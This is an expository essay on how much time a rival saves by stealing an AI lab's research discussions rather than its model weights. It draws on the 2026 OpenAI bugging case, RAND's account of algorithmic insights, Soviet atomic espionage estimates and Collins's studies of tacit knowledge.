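# How Much of an AI Lead Is Lost When Only Research Discussions Are Stolen

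## What is taken when only research discussions are stolen

Stealing research discussions is a kind of industrial espionage in which a spy gains access to a laboratory's meetings, messages, notes or slides, but not to what the laboratory has built. In artificial intelligence (AI), that is a trained model, a very large file of learned numbers. A rival that copies the file can run the model at once, while one that steals only the discussions gets ideas, results and plans, and still has to build its own model. Governments and companies dealing with atomic bombs, aircraft and computer chips have had to ask how much time such a theft saves a rival, and the AI industry has faced the same question since 2023.

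### Two intrusions at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 a security team at OpenAI swept an executive conference room and found a recorder in a USB port on the back of the television. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier and encrypted its contents, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025 and was not authorized to attend meetings in that room. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting private conversations, and his trial should start on 20 January 2027. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

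Prosecutors wrote that meetings in the room often covered proprietary research, product plans, technical progress, dealings with government and commercial relationships. Much of this is strategy. Executives deciding what to fund and ship presumably talk more about which projects are working than about the exact settings of a training run.

The contents of the recordings are not public. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights (the learned numbers), source code or customer data. At that point, neither the company nor the FBI had evidence that anything had leaked, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026, *Fortune*). OpenAI's list of things apparently untouched does not include research discussions, which are what a microphone would pick up.

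By late November, prosecutors also said that investigators had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's own computer. They said these included dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many touching on what may be trade secrets. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) relays this from CNBC. If the dates are right, the recorder behind the television cannot have made most of the September recordings, because it was installed only on about 28 September. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files. If so, he took more than discussions.

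The defence answers that prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. On 24 November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," as quoted from the *New York Times* in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) notes that prosecutors did not explain in the complaint what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings. No trial has tested either side's account. The case gives a good idea of what a listener in such a room could hear, but so far it gives no information about how a rival could use it.

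An earlier intrusion at OpenAI came closer to the research. Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and stolen details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to two people who knew of the incident. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, later warned the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his description of its security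 and of this incident. No public evidence links the stolen details to any rival's model.

### How a lab makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Building one requires computing power (usually many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months), data, algorithms, and staff who know how to combine them.

Building a model starts with an architecture, a plan of the calculations the model will carry out. The plan includes billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, engineers feed the model enormous quantities of text in small pieces, and the model predicts each piece from those before it. After each batch of predictions, a training algorithm computes how each weight contributed to the errors and shifts it slightly in the direction that would have reduced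 them. Over trillions of pieces, the weights come to encode grammar, facts, and a good deal of skill at reasoning and programming. In post-training, the lab adjusts the same weights further, using examples of good answers or scores for the model's attempts at tasks, until the model follows instructions and is useful. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

Researchers test changes on small models before committing months of computing to a full run. Most changes do not help, and some that help at small scale fail at large scale. This testing produces a recipe, and a lab's advantage lies partly in that recipe and partly in knowing which others to avoid.

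A thief could target several things in such a lab. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips to run them has the finished model's abilities that day. The source code records the methods exactly, including many small choices that no one would think to mention in a meeting. The data include the cleaned text, as well as the scored answers and practice tasks used in post-training, which can be expensive to make. The staff, whom a rival can hire but not copy, know all of this and have skills they have never written down.

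Discussions contain less technical detail than any of these. A remark that a new training method cut costs by a third does not describe the method. But discussions also include things that the weights and much of the code lack: the reasons for a choice, the size of the gain, the experiments that failed, and what the lab plans to try next. A rival with a year of the lab's meetings may learn what it tried and abandoned, which could spare the rival many experiments.

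### RAND's account of algorithmic insights

The fullest public account of what a thief of ideas obtains is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), from the American research organisation RAND. It defines algorithmic insights as "the novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities. The definition includes both the bare idea and its practical implementation, but excludes computing power, raw datasets, trained weights, and general knowledge that is already public.

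Insights can be sorted by the stage at which a lab uses them. Pretraining insights include new architectures, training algorithms, better ways to clean and select data, and discoveries about how performance grows with scale. Post-training insights improve a model after its base training, often cheaply. Inference insights make the finished model faster or cheaper to run, or improve its answers, for example by having it write out intermediate reasoning steps.

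The same insight often exists in several forms. A training recipe may be code on a server, a page of internal documentation and a set of habits in the people who developed it. Each form is open to a different kind of theft, so someone who steals only discussions may well get the insight in just one form, perhaps the least complete.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe four properties that determine how easily an insight leaks. The first is size. A tuning trick fits into a few sentences, while a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The second is access, the number of people who need the insight for their work. The third is medium, which is where the insight is kept, whether in documents, code, slides or someone's memory. The fourth is observability, which is whether outsiders can work out the insight from the model's behaviour. They could easily notice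 the general idea of a model that reasons at length before answering, but a subtle change in training may leave no visible trace.

An insight's value to the thief also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays useful before something better replaces it or someone else discovers it independently, which can take anywhere from weeks to years.

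Together, these properties suggest that stolen talk is worth most when the insight is small enough to put into words, invisible from outside, useful on the thief's own systems and unlikely to turn up elsewhere soon. In the OpenAI case, few people may attend an executive meeting, but those who do hear short accounts of work from many teams, so one microphone there could pick up a little about each.

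Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Participants in their workshop thought that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. That is a reasonable judgement about the idea, but it comes from a panel of twenty experts rather than a record of actual thefts. Making an idea work is also harder than passing it on.

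They also compare stolen insights with stolen weights. Weights give a thief a working capability immediately, with no further research. An insight gives what they call a generative advantage, meaning that the thief can apply it to one model after another, so they regard some insights as strategically worth more than any single model. But a training recipe is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief without them might sell it to someone who has them. The two kinds of theft also overlap somewhat, because a thief who has the weights can infer some of the methods behind them.

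Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method in which people compare a model's answers and training then favours the kind they prefer. Someone who had stolen its core techniques before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they went on to train. But researchers published the method in 2017, demonstrating it on video games and simulated robots, and OpenAI did not use it to turn a large language model into ChatGPT until 2022. For most of those years anyone could read the description, yet few people acted on it. An eavesdropper in, say, 2021 could have learned from a single sentence in a recorded meeting that this particular published idea was worth a great deal of effort.

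### Lead, time saved and the share of the lead lost

To ask how much a theft costs the leading lab, one needs a measure. The *lead* is the number of months that pass before a rival matches what the leader can do now. The *time saved* is how much earlier the rival reaches that capability because of the theft. The *share of the lead lost* is the second divided by the first, taking the lead as it would have been without the theft:

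share of the lead lost = (months without the theft − months with it) ÷ months without the theft

Suppose a lab reaches some capability on 1 January 2027 and its rival would have matched it on 1 January 2028, a lead of twelve months. If stolen discussions let the rival match it on 1 October 2027 instead, the rival saves three months and the lab loses 3 ÷ 12, or 25 per cent, of its lead. The same three months would be half of a six-month lead, so the percentage is hard to interpret without the length of the lead.

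The date on which the rival would have reached the same point without stealing is hard to estimate, because no one ever observes it. Even without spying, rivals shorten the lead by reading published papers, hiring the leader's former staff, and training their own models on the outputs of the leader's products, which is known as distillation. An estimate that leaves this out will attribute too much of the rival's progress to the theft.

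If a rival would have found a technique on its own within two months, stealing it today saves the rival about two months at most, however important the technique is. The theft can even slow the rival down, if the rival spends months on an idea that sounded promising in a meeting but that the lab later dropped.

The measure also refers to a fixed capability. The leader in the example will have advanced by October 2027, and a loss of 25 per cent does not measure how far ahead it is by then. Its lead at that point depends on whether the stolen material keeps helping the rival. A technique that also works on the next generation of models may save the rival time again, and a recorded plan may help it work towards something the leader has not yet built.

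Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expressly decline to estimate any of these quantities or the effect of stealing particular insights. Their main product is a set of five security levels for labs that have already decided what to protect. Their summary warns that theft or leakage could "compress years of AI progress" for an adversary, but they give no estimate to support this possibility. It also seems at odds with their own observation that some innovations confer an advantage for only weeks.

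## How much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb project

The Soviet theft of atomic secrets in the 1940s is probably the best-documented case of a rival catching up with the help of stolen research. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, on 29 August 1949. By then, Soviet agents had spent years inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme in which Britain and Canada took part. Russian archives have since opened enough for historians to compare what the spies sent with how Soviet scientists used it.

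The spies handed over written calculations, sketches and small samples of uranium, so they presumably saved the Soviet Union more time than overheard discussions alone would have. But they did not steal a bomb, or enough nuclear material to make one, so the Soviet Union still had to build everything itself, much as a rival with a lab's research discussions would have to train its own model.

### What the spies sent

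In an atomic bomb, neutrons split heavy nuclei, and each split releases energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. The Americans used two materials that can sustain this chain reaction fast enough to explode. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, so engineers have to separate it from the rest, a process called enrichment. Plutonium forms from uranium inside a nuclear reactor. In early 1940 few physicists knew whether a bomb would need kilograms or tons of such material.

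In July 1941, a committee of six British physicists, code-named MAUD, concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb and that Britain could build one in about two to three years. John Cairncross, secretary to a British minister, passed their report to Soviet intelligence, and it reached Moscow by October 1941. The Soviets did not act on it then, and the historian David Holloway gave two reasons in *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The German army was driving towards Moscow, and a bomb three years away would not stop it. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, also suspected a trap. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Barry Rosenberg's account of Holloway's book in Carnegie Quarterly, quotes an intelligence officer who said Beria feared that the enemy wanted to lure the country into spending huge sums on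 work with no future.

Stalin ordered a small research project only on 28 September 1942, after intelligence about German work reached him by another route. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge, read the MAUD report that autumn, about a year after it arrived. He wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

Yet two of those physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had already calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material, close to the British figure of 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms). They started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had openly published, and the German invasion stopped their work before they could publish their own. So the stolen report added mainly confirmation, along with a proposed method of enrichment. It might have persuaded the leadership to start earlier, but it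 did not do so in the first year.

Facts that the Soviets could not measure were more valuable. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist and secret communist, moved to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in August 1944. He reported that plutonium has a high rate of spontaneous fission, in which nuclei split without a neutron to trigger them. In the simplest bomb design, a gun fires one piece of material into another. *The atomic bomb* (2026) explains that this design fails with plutonium because stray neutrons from one of its isotopes, plutonium-240, start the chain reaction before the pieces have fully come together, and the bomb fizzles. Plutonium needs implosion instead, in which shaped explosives drive a shock wave inwards and squeeze the core from all sides.

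Soviet physicists understood spontaneous fission, which two of them had discovered in uranium in 1940. But they had no plutonium to test, and their first experimental reactor did not run until December 1946. Without Fuchs, they might have spent a year or more designing a plutonium gun that could not work.

In June 1945 Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist who made moulds for the explosive charges, also passed on information from Los Alamos. In *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), the historian calls this combination ideal because Soviet intelligence could compare three accounts from people with very different jobs. Khariton, the chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. But they could not be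 sure that Fuchs's description was reliable, so Khariton and his colleagues had to check everything themselves, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

Haynes thinks the spies helped most by showing what had worked and what had not. The Americans had built three plants to enrich uranium, each using a different process, and gaseous diffusion proved far better than the other two. Fuchs had worked on gaseous diffusion in New York. A reader of his reports could in principle have ignored the other processes, just as an AI lab's rival could skip the lab's failed experiments. But Holloway says the Soviet Union, like the United States, pursued every approach because Stalin wanted a bomb as soon as possible. If so, the Soviet Union saved less time by avoiding failed approaches than Haynes suggests.

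### What the Soviets still had to build

Even knowing how to make a bomb, the Soviet Union still had to find the uranium for one. In August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would get it, because no one had seriously prospected for it. They did not learn until 1946 that the Erzgebirge mountains, in the Soviet zone of Germany, held very large deposits. Holloway cites official figures for 1951 showing that more than 600,000 people were involved in the project in some way. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, more than 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union, and more than 200,000 worked in construction. The weapons laboratory, enrichment plants, plutonium centre and similar sites employed about 100,000.

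One find in Germany suggests how much the raw material mattered. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went there in May 1945 and tracked down 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Khariton later said Kurchatov had estimated that this saved them a year in building the experimental reactor. A year is also the low end of historians' usual estimates of the time saved by all the espionage. The comparison is rough, since a year saved on an experimental reactor need not bring the bomb a year closer, and Kurchatov's figure comes to us third-hand. But Kurchatov had read the spies' reports, so he could judge the value of both the uranium and the intelligence.

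The larger reactor that produced plutonium for weapons started up in June 1948. Holloway says that problems forced the engineers to close this first production reactor for a year. A year-long closure is hard to fit before the August 1949 test, because the plutonium had to be made in the same fourteen months. The closure may have been shorter or continued after the test.

Uranium enrichment went worse, even though Fuchs had sent the theory of gaseous diffusion and extensive data on the American process. The Soviets obtained no highly enriched uranium until 1951, six years after the Americans had dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima. Holloway says that if they had had it sooner, their first bomb would have been a gun-type uranium bomb and not a copy of the plutonium bomb. Fuchs supplied both the bomb design and the diffusion data, and he knew both subjects at first hand, so the difference seems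 to lie in what the Soviets needed in order to use each. A small team of excellent physicists could check and copy a bomb, but a diffusion plant is a vast factory, and some of the skill of building and running one is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down.

Kurchatov originally set 1947 as the date for a bomb. Beria had to write to Stalin that the project could not meet that date. Further delays pushed the test to August 1949, about two years late, even though the project had a proven design.

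### What Kurchatov could not tell his scientists

Very few people working on the bomb knew about the spies. Kurchatov shared some of the documents with Khariton and a handful of others. He proposed promising lines of research to everyone else and suggested ideas in meetings and seminars as though he had thought of them himself. Many of his colleagues believed another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and he gained a great reputation for scientific intuition.

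The secrecy protected the agents, but it led physicists to repeat work whose results were already in Kurchatov's files. It also meant that the people best able to judge a document could not read it. It is hard to say by how many months this delayed the first atomic bomb. Some of the repetition would have been necessary anyway, because the few who saw the documents did not fully trust them.

The hydrogen bomb provides the clearest example of the harm done by withholding intelligence from scientists. The bomb gets part of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, so its designers needed to know how readily deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, react with each other. German Goncharov, a physicist at the Soviet weapons laboratory who later worked from closed Russian archives, reports in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996) that Soviet intelligence had an approximate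 formula for the reaction in 1945 and experimental data by March 1948. In June 1948 the government set up a new team under the physicist Igor Tamm to study fusion, but gave it neither the formula nor the data. Two of its members, Andrei Sakharov and Vitaly Ginzburg, had to guess, and assumed that deuterium reacts with tritium about as readily as it does with itself. It actually reacts many tens of times more readily with tritium.

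In March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let Tamm and another physicist see the stolen data. Two officials objected that this would reveal the documents to "extra" people, but agreed to send the numbers without saying where they came from. The numbers went out on 27 April, twelve days after the American journal *Physical Review* published similar data.

The team therefore went ten months without a fact that its own government had stolen, and the fact was no longer secret when it arrived. The damage was probably small. Ginzburg had already proposed lithium-6 deuteride, the fuel that the Soviets later used, without knowing how good it was, and in 1949 the hydrogen bomb still could not be built until the atomic bomb was ready. But the same rules covered all of the stolen material, and Goncharov could trace this delay only because the dates of the request, the reply and the publication survive.

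### Estimates of the time saved

Estimates of the time the spies saved commonly fall between one and two years. The earliest official estimate comes from the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Their report, *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), concluded that four spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months, because the Soviets had received results from Los Alamos early and could avoid many mistakes and "costly false leads" that had delayed the Americans.

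The staff supported the figure with a guess that the American project would have been at least 18 months further along if it had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945. But the United States was rich and had uranium to hand, so the guess may not apply to the Soviet Union, which was in ruins and short of uranium. The staff also counted two men whose contribution is doubtful. Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist in the Canadian and British programmes, fled to the Soviet Union in September 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, and the staff did not know whether he had passed on anything before then. Alan Nunn May spied in Canada, where Soviet efforts produced nothing of direct relevance to weapons design, according to *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021).

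On the other hand, the staff did not count Hall or Oscar Seborer, a spy at Los Alamos whom historians uncovered only in 2019 (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019). The staff also had no access to Soviet records, so they were judging what the spies could have sent more than what the Soviets did with it.

A 1994 newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists says that the spies together may have saved about two years "according to some estimates", without saying whose. Haynes gives no number and says only that espionage let the Soviets build a bomb much faster and more cheaply, with a fraction of the time and manpower that the Americans had needed. That is difficult to accept as it stands, because the Soviet crash programme involved more than 600,000 people and took longer than the Manhattan Project. It lasted 48 months from August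 1945, while the Manhattan Project tested a bomb 35 months after its formal start in August 1942. Haynes may still be right that the Soviets would have needed even more time and people without the spies.

Holloway's estimate rests on the best knowledge of the Soviet side. Carnegie Quarterly reports his view that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. He points to the quality of Soviet physics. By 1941, Soviet physicists had gone a long way towards working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction. Measured from August 1949, his dates imply that espionage saved 16 to 40 months, a wider range than the usual estimate of one to two years.

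In *The Principal Uncertainty*, Houghton (2013) found a consensus in American intelligence that the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, almost four years after the actual first test. That gap is a poor measure of the time espionage saved. Houghton describes the forecasts as mainly wild speculation, based on little information from inside the Soviet Union, so they would have been unreliable even if no one had stolen anything.

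With the theft, the Americans' lead was 49 months. If the spies saved the Soviets 12 months, the lead without them would have been 49 + 12 = 61 months, and the Americans lost 12 ÷ 61, or about 20 per cent of it. If the spies saved 24 months, the lead would have been 73 months, and the Americans lost 24 ÷ 73, or about 33 per cent.

| Basis of the estimate | Months saved | Lead without spying (months) | Share of the lead lost |
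|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the usual range | 12 | 61 | 20% |
| Holloway, bomb at the start of 1951 | 16 | 65 | 25% |
| Joint Committee's minimum | 18 | 67 | 27% |
| Federation of American Scientists, and high end of the usual range | 24 | 73 | 33% |
| Holloway, bomb at the end of 1952 | 40 | 89 | 45% |

These percentages refer to a single test explosion. By 1948 the Americans had 56 bombs, and matching that took the Soviets considerably longer.

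Few of the people making such estimates have been neutral. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) describes a bitter dispute in 1990s Russia between scientists and intelligence veterans over who deserved the credit. Kurchatov's testimony is better evidence than either side's memoirs, because he wrote it at the time and in secret. He told a senior official that the intelligence had let his scientists "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work, but he did not say how much time this saved.

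### The bomb without the spies

Even without an agent in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union would have learned the most important fact, that an atomic bomb works, when Hiroshima was bombed on 6 August 1945. The bombing did more to speed up the Soviet project than all the earlier secret reports, which Beria could dismiss as disinformation. In May 1945, after years of reading these reports, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. On 20 August, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority.

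An estimate of the time saved by spying should therefore exclude the time saved by knowing that a bomb could be built, at least from August 1945 onwards. Even before then, the physicist Georgii Flerov worked out without help from spies that the Americans had a secret project. He noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. The Americans also published an official account of their work, the Smyth Report, in August 1945, which helped Soviet scientists choose among the possible routes to a bomb.

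The spies helped start Kurchatov's project in 1942, and he was designing a reactor by 1943. Without them, the Soviets might have begun that work later, and they would have lacked the warning about plutonium, the implosion design and much of the detail on reactors and enrichment.

The stolen design saved time only if the Soviets would otherwise have had enough plutonium for a bomb before they had a working design. The reactor that made the plutonium started only in June 1948. Suppose Soviet physicists had discovered the problem with plutonium on their own in 1947, using small samples from the experimental reactor, and had then taken three years to develop implosion. They would have had a bomb in 1950, and the stolen design would have saved them about a year. If implosion had taken two years, the design would have saved almost nothing, because they would still have been waiting for plutonium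 in 1949.

These durations are only illustrative, but they make it look unlikely that espionage saved three years or more unless it also greatly sped up plutonium production. It may have helped somewhat there, since several agents reported on reactors or other parts of production. One to two years seems a reasonable range for the whole effort, and the lower half of that range is easier to defend than Holloway's upper limit of 40 months.

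### The hydrogen bomb

Fuchs also told the Soviets about American plans for a hydrogen bomb, but those plans were wrong. In Edward Teller's early design, the "classical Super", a fission bomb at one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium was supposed to ignite fusion, which would then spread down the cylinder like a flame. American calculations eventually proved that it would not spread. *John von Neumann and Klaus Fuchs* (Bernstein, 2010) describes a test in May 1951 that ignited fusion but also showed that the burning would not spread, because the heat radiated away too quickly.

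The Soviets learned of this design in stages. Documents from September 1945 contained parts of the theory. In September 1947 Fuchs described the American work aloud to Aleksandr Feklisov, a Soviet agent in London. Feklisov was not a physicist, and according to Goncharov, his report gave the details only very roughly. In March 1948 Fuchs gave him documents with a full description of the design, graphs and experimental data. Within three months the Soviet government had ordered a formal programme. An eavesdropper on an AI lab could lose technical details in the same way, unless the recording goes to someone who understands the subject.

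Zeldovich had access to the new documents, and his group worked on the "Tube", the Soviet version of Teller's cylinder. In the autumn of 1948, Sakharov, who was in Tamm's group and had not seen the documents, was checking the Zeldovich group's calculations when he thought of a different design, a sphere with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. The Soviets tested this "layer cake" in August 1953, and it yielded 400 kilotons, about 20 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb. It was a usable weapon, although hard to scale up much further. The first Soviet thermonuclear bomb therefore came from a group without the stolen design, while several of the country's best theoretical groups worked on the Tube until around the end of 1953 and then gave it up.

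In 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam proposed a better design for the American hydrogen bomb. It had two separate stages, with radiation from a fission bomb compressing the fusion fuel in the second. The United States tested the first such device in November 1952, with a yield of more than 10 megatons. Even before that test, American physicists were arguing over whether Fuchs had given away the principle behind this design too. Hans Bethe wrote in May 1952 that if the Russians had built on Fuchs's information, "it must have led to the same failure". Teller replied that the step from the old design to the new one was smaller than Bethe thought. He also feared that Fuchs had revealed radiation implosion, the use of radiation to compress the fuel, which physicists at Los Alamos had discussed in 1946.

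Teller was right that the documents Fuchs passed on in 1948 included radiation implosion. It was part of a device that Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had designed to ignite the cylinder. But Bethe was largely right about what came of it. Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates* (1996), explains that Soviet physicists thought an ordinary shock wave could ignite the cylinder more simply, so they kept Fuchs's version as a backup and did not analyse it. They had one of the central ideas of the modern hydrogen bomb for six years, but in a design where it did not look important.

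Soviet scientists found the two-stage principle for themselves in March and April 1954. On 1 March the Americans had set off a very powerful explosion in the Pacific, which convinced them that an effective design existed. It could not be the Tube, which they had just abandoned, or a larger layer cake, so it had to have two stages. As with Hiroshima, the news that a weapon worked was enough to redirect the effort without espionage. In *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2017), Wellerstein and Geist argue from declassified documents that the layer cake also helped. A sketch from January 1954 shows what looks like a layer cake in a box next to an atomic bomb that would compress it, with only the use of radiation still missing.

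The Soviets tested their two-stage bomb in November 1955, about 37 months after the Americans. The gap was a year shorter than for the first atomic bomb, although this time the spies had provided no design that worked. By then the Soviet Union had the reactors, the materials and many experienced designers.

Hirsch and Mathews asked in a 1990 article, reissued by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), whether the Soviets had another source of information about the American programme. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claim in *The Nuclear Express* that a spy at Los Alamos gave the Soviets the secret, but historians called their case sketchy, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). A November 1955 letter to the Soviet leadership counts against a leak. In it, Kurchatov, Khariton and others wrote that they did not know whether the Americans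 had come up with the same idea, though they thought it likely from the size of the American explosions.

The stolen plans probably saved the Soviets little or no time in building a working two-stage bomb, and may have delayed it. Fuchs's material did give them data on fusion reactions before publication, and it alarmed the leadership into funding the work. It may also have sent them down the wrong path, though the Americans had chosen that path on their own, and Soviet physicists might well have done the same. Sakharov also persuaded the government in 1953 to pursue a larger layer cake that soon proved unpromising, a mistake that did not come from abroad. But the Soviets kept working on the Tube for almost three years after the Americans had found something better, and they found the two-stage principle within months of dropping it.

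## Why written instructions often fail to transfer a skill

The Soviet Union took four years to copy a bomb that its spies had described in detail, partly because it had to make the plutonium first. But people working from publicly available instructions have had similar trouble copying devices that cost a few hundred pounds.

Sociologists of science usually explain this with an idea from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and a beginner who has read a correct account of the physics will still fall off. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit and thought that science depends on it. He also had a political motive, according to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013). He feared state control of research, and the idea that scientists had knowledge no government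 could take from them supported his case.

A spy also needs to know whether anyone can take a skill. The British sociologist Harry Collins gathered some of the best evidence by tracking whether particular skills passed from one laboratory to another.

### A laser that nobody built from a paper

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied laboratories that were all trying to build a transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. The laser sends an electric discharge through gas at ordinary air pressure, where the current tends to collapse into a single arc, which is useless for a laser. The inventors solved this by using pulses too short for an arc to form, and by sending the discharge across the laser beam instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simplest version could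 build another in a few days.

The inventors worked at a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin. They had a laser running early in 1968 but kept it secret until they announced it in January 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. One was a defence laboratory that he calls Grimbledon, another belonged to the government, and five were university departments. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain. The laser suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether a laboratory had succeeded by whether its laser worked.

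British researchers had plenty to read about the TEA laser. Most of them first heard of it from a short note in *New Scientist*. A more detailed journal article followed in June 1970, and about thirteen papers a quarter then cited it. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere, could not get it to run, and gave up.

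Every successful laboratory in the study except Origin had learned from one that already had a working laser. Collins traced twelve such transfers. Four involved someone moving for a long period, for example on a fellowship or student placement, and the others relied on visits and telephone calls. After one visit, people often built a laser that failed, then phoned or went back. A spy usually has the details of a system but has never built one. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone in that position, who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser himself, and both failed.

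Some of the gaps in the written record were deliberate. A member of Origin told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists also withheld information from visitors by answering their questions but volunteering nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

The inventors could not have written a complete recipe even if they had wanted to, because they did not fully understand the device. One developer had four contradictory theories of how it worked. The electrodes show how this could waste time and money. A laboratory with a working laser supplied equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One of the laboratories trying to copy them found this impossible. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one had used lengths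 of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that communication between the laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

He admits that he chose a field likely to show the effect. It was new, so few people had picked up the necessary skills as students, and it was experimental, so much of the skill lay in handling equipment. The study also does not show that contact is strictly necessary, because a strong laboratory could come close to inventing the device for itself. Grimbledon and a French laboratory had missed the simpler version of the laser, but they were no more than six months behind Origin in building a more advanced one.

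### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

A measurement on sapphire crystals took far longer to spread. Physicists who build detectors for gravitational waves want mirrors made of a material that rings for a long time when struck, because such a material adds less noise to the signal. They describe this property with the quality factor, or Q, which is 2π times the energy stored in a vibration divided by the energy lost in each cycle. If a crystal vibrates at frequency *f*, its movement shrinks to about 37 per cent of the starting size in a time of

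Q ÷ (π × *f*)

From about 1980, a group led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University reported Qs of up to 400 million in sapphire at room temperature. Groups in the United States, Australia and Scotland tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. For a small crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second, a Q of 400 million means a decay time of about 53 minutes, and a Q of 50 million means less than 7 minutes. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results, and others could not rule out that the Russians had special crystals.

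The experiment is simple to describe. The experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it, pumps out the air, makes the crystal vibrate and measures how fast the vibration dies away. But energy also leaks into the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, and every leak makes the vibration die away faster, so the sapphire looks worse than it is.

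In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) followed a group at Glasgow University that finally measured a high Q in sapphire. In the summer of 1998 some members spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left behind a crystal he said was good, but the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks, tried 20 suspensions, and never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found he had been wrong about the crystal. They still trusted him because they had seen how he worked. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after about 90 hours in the laboratory in one week they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

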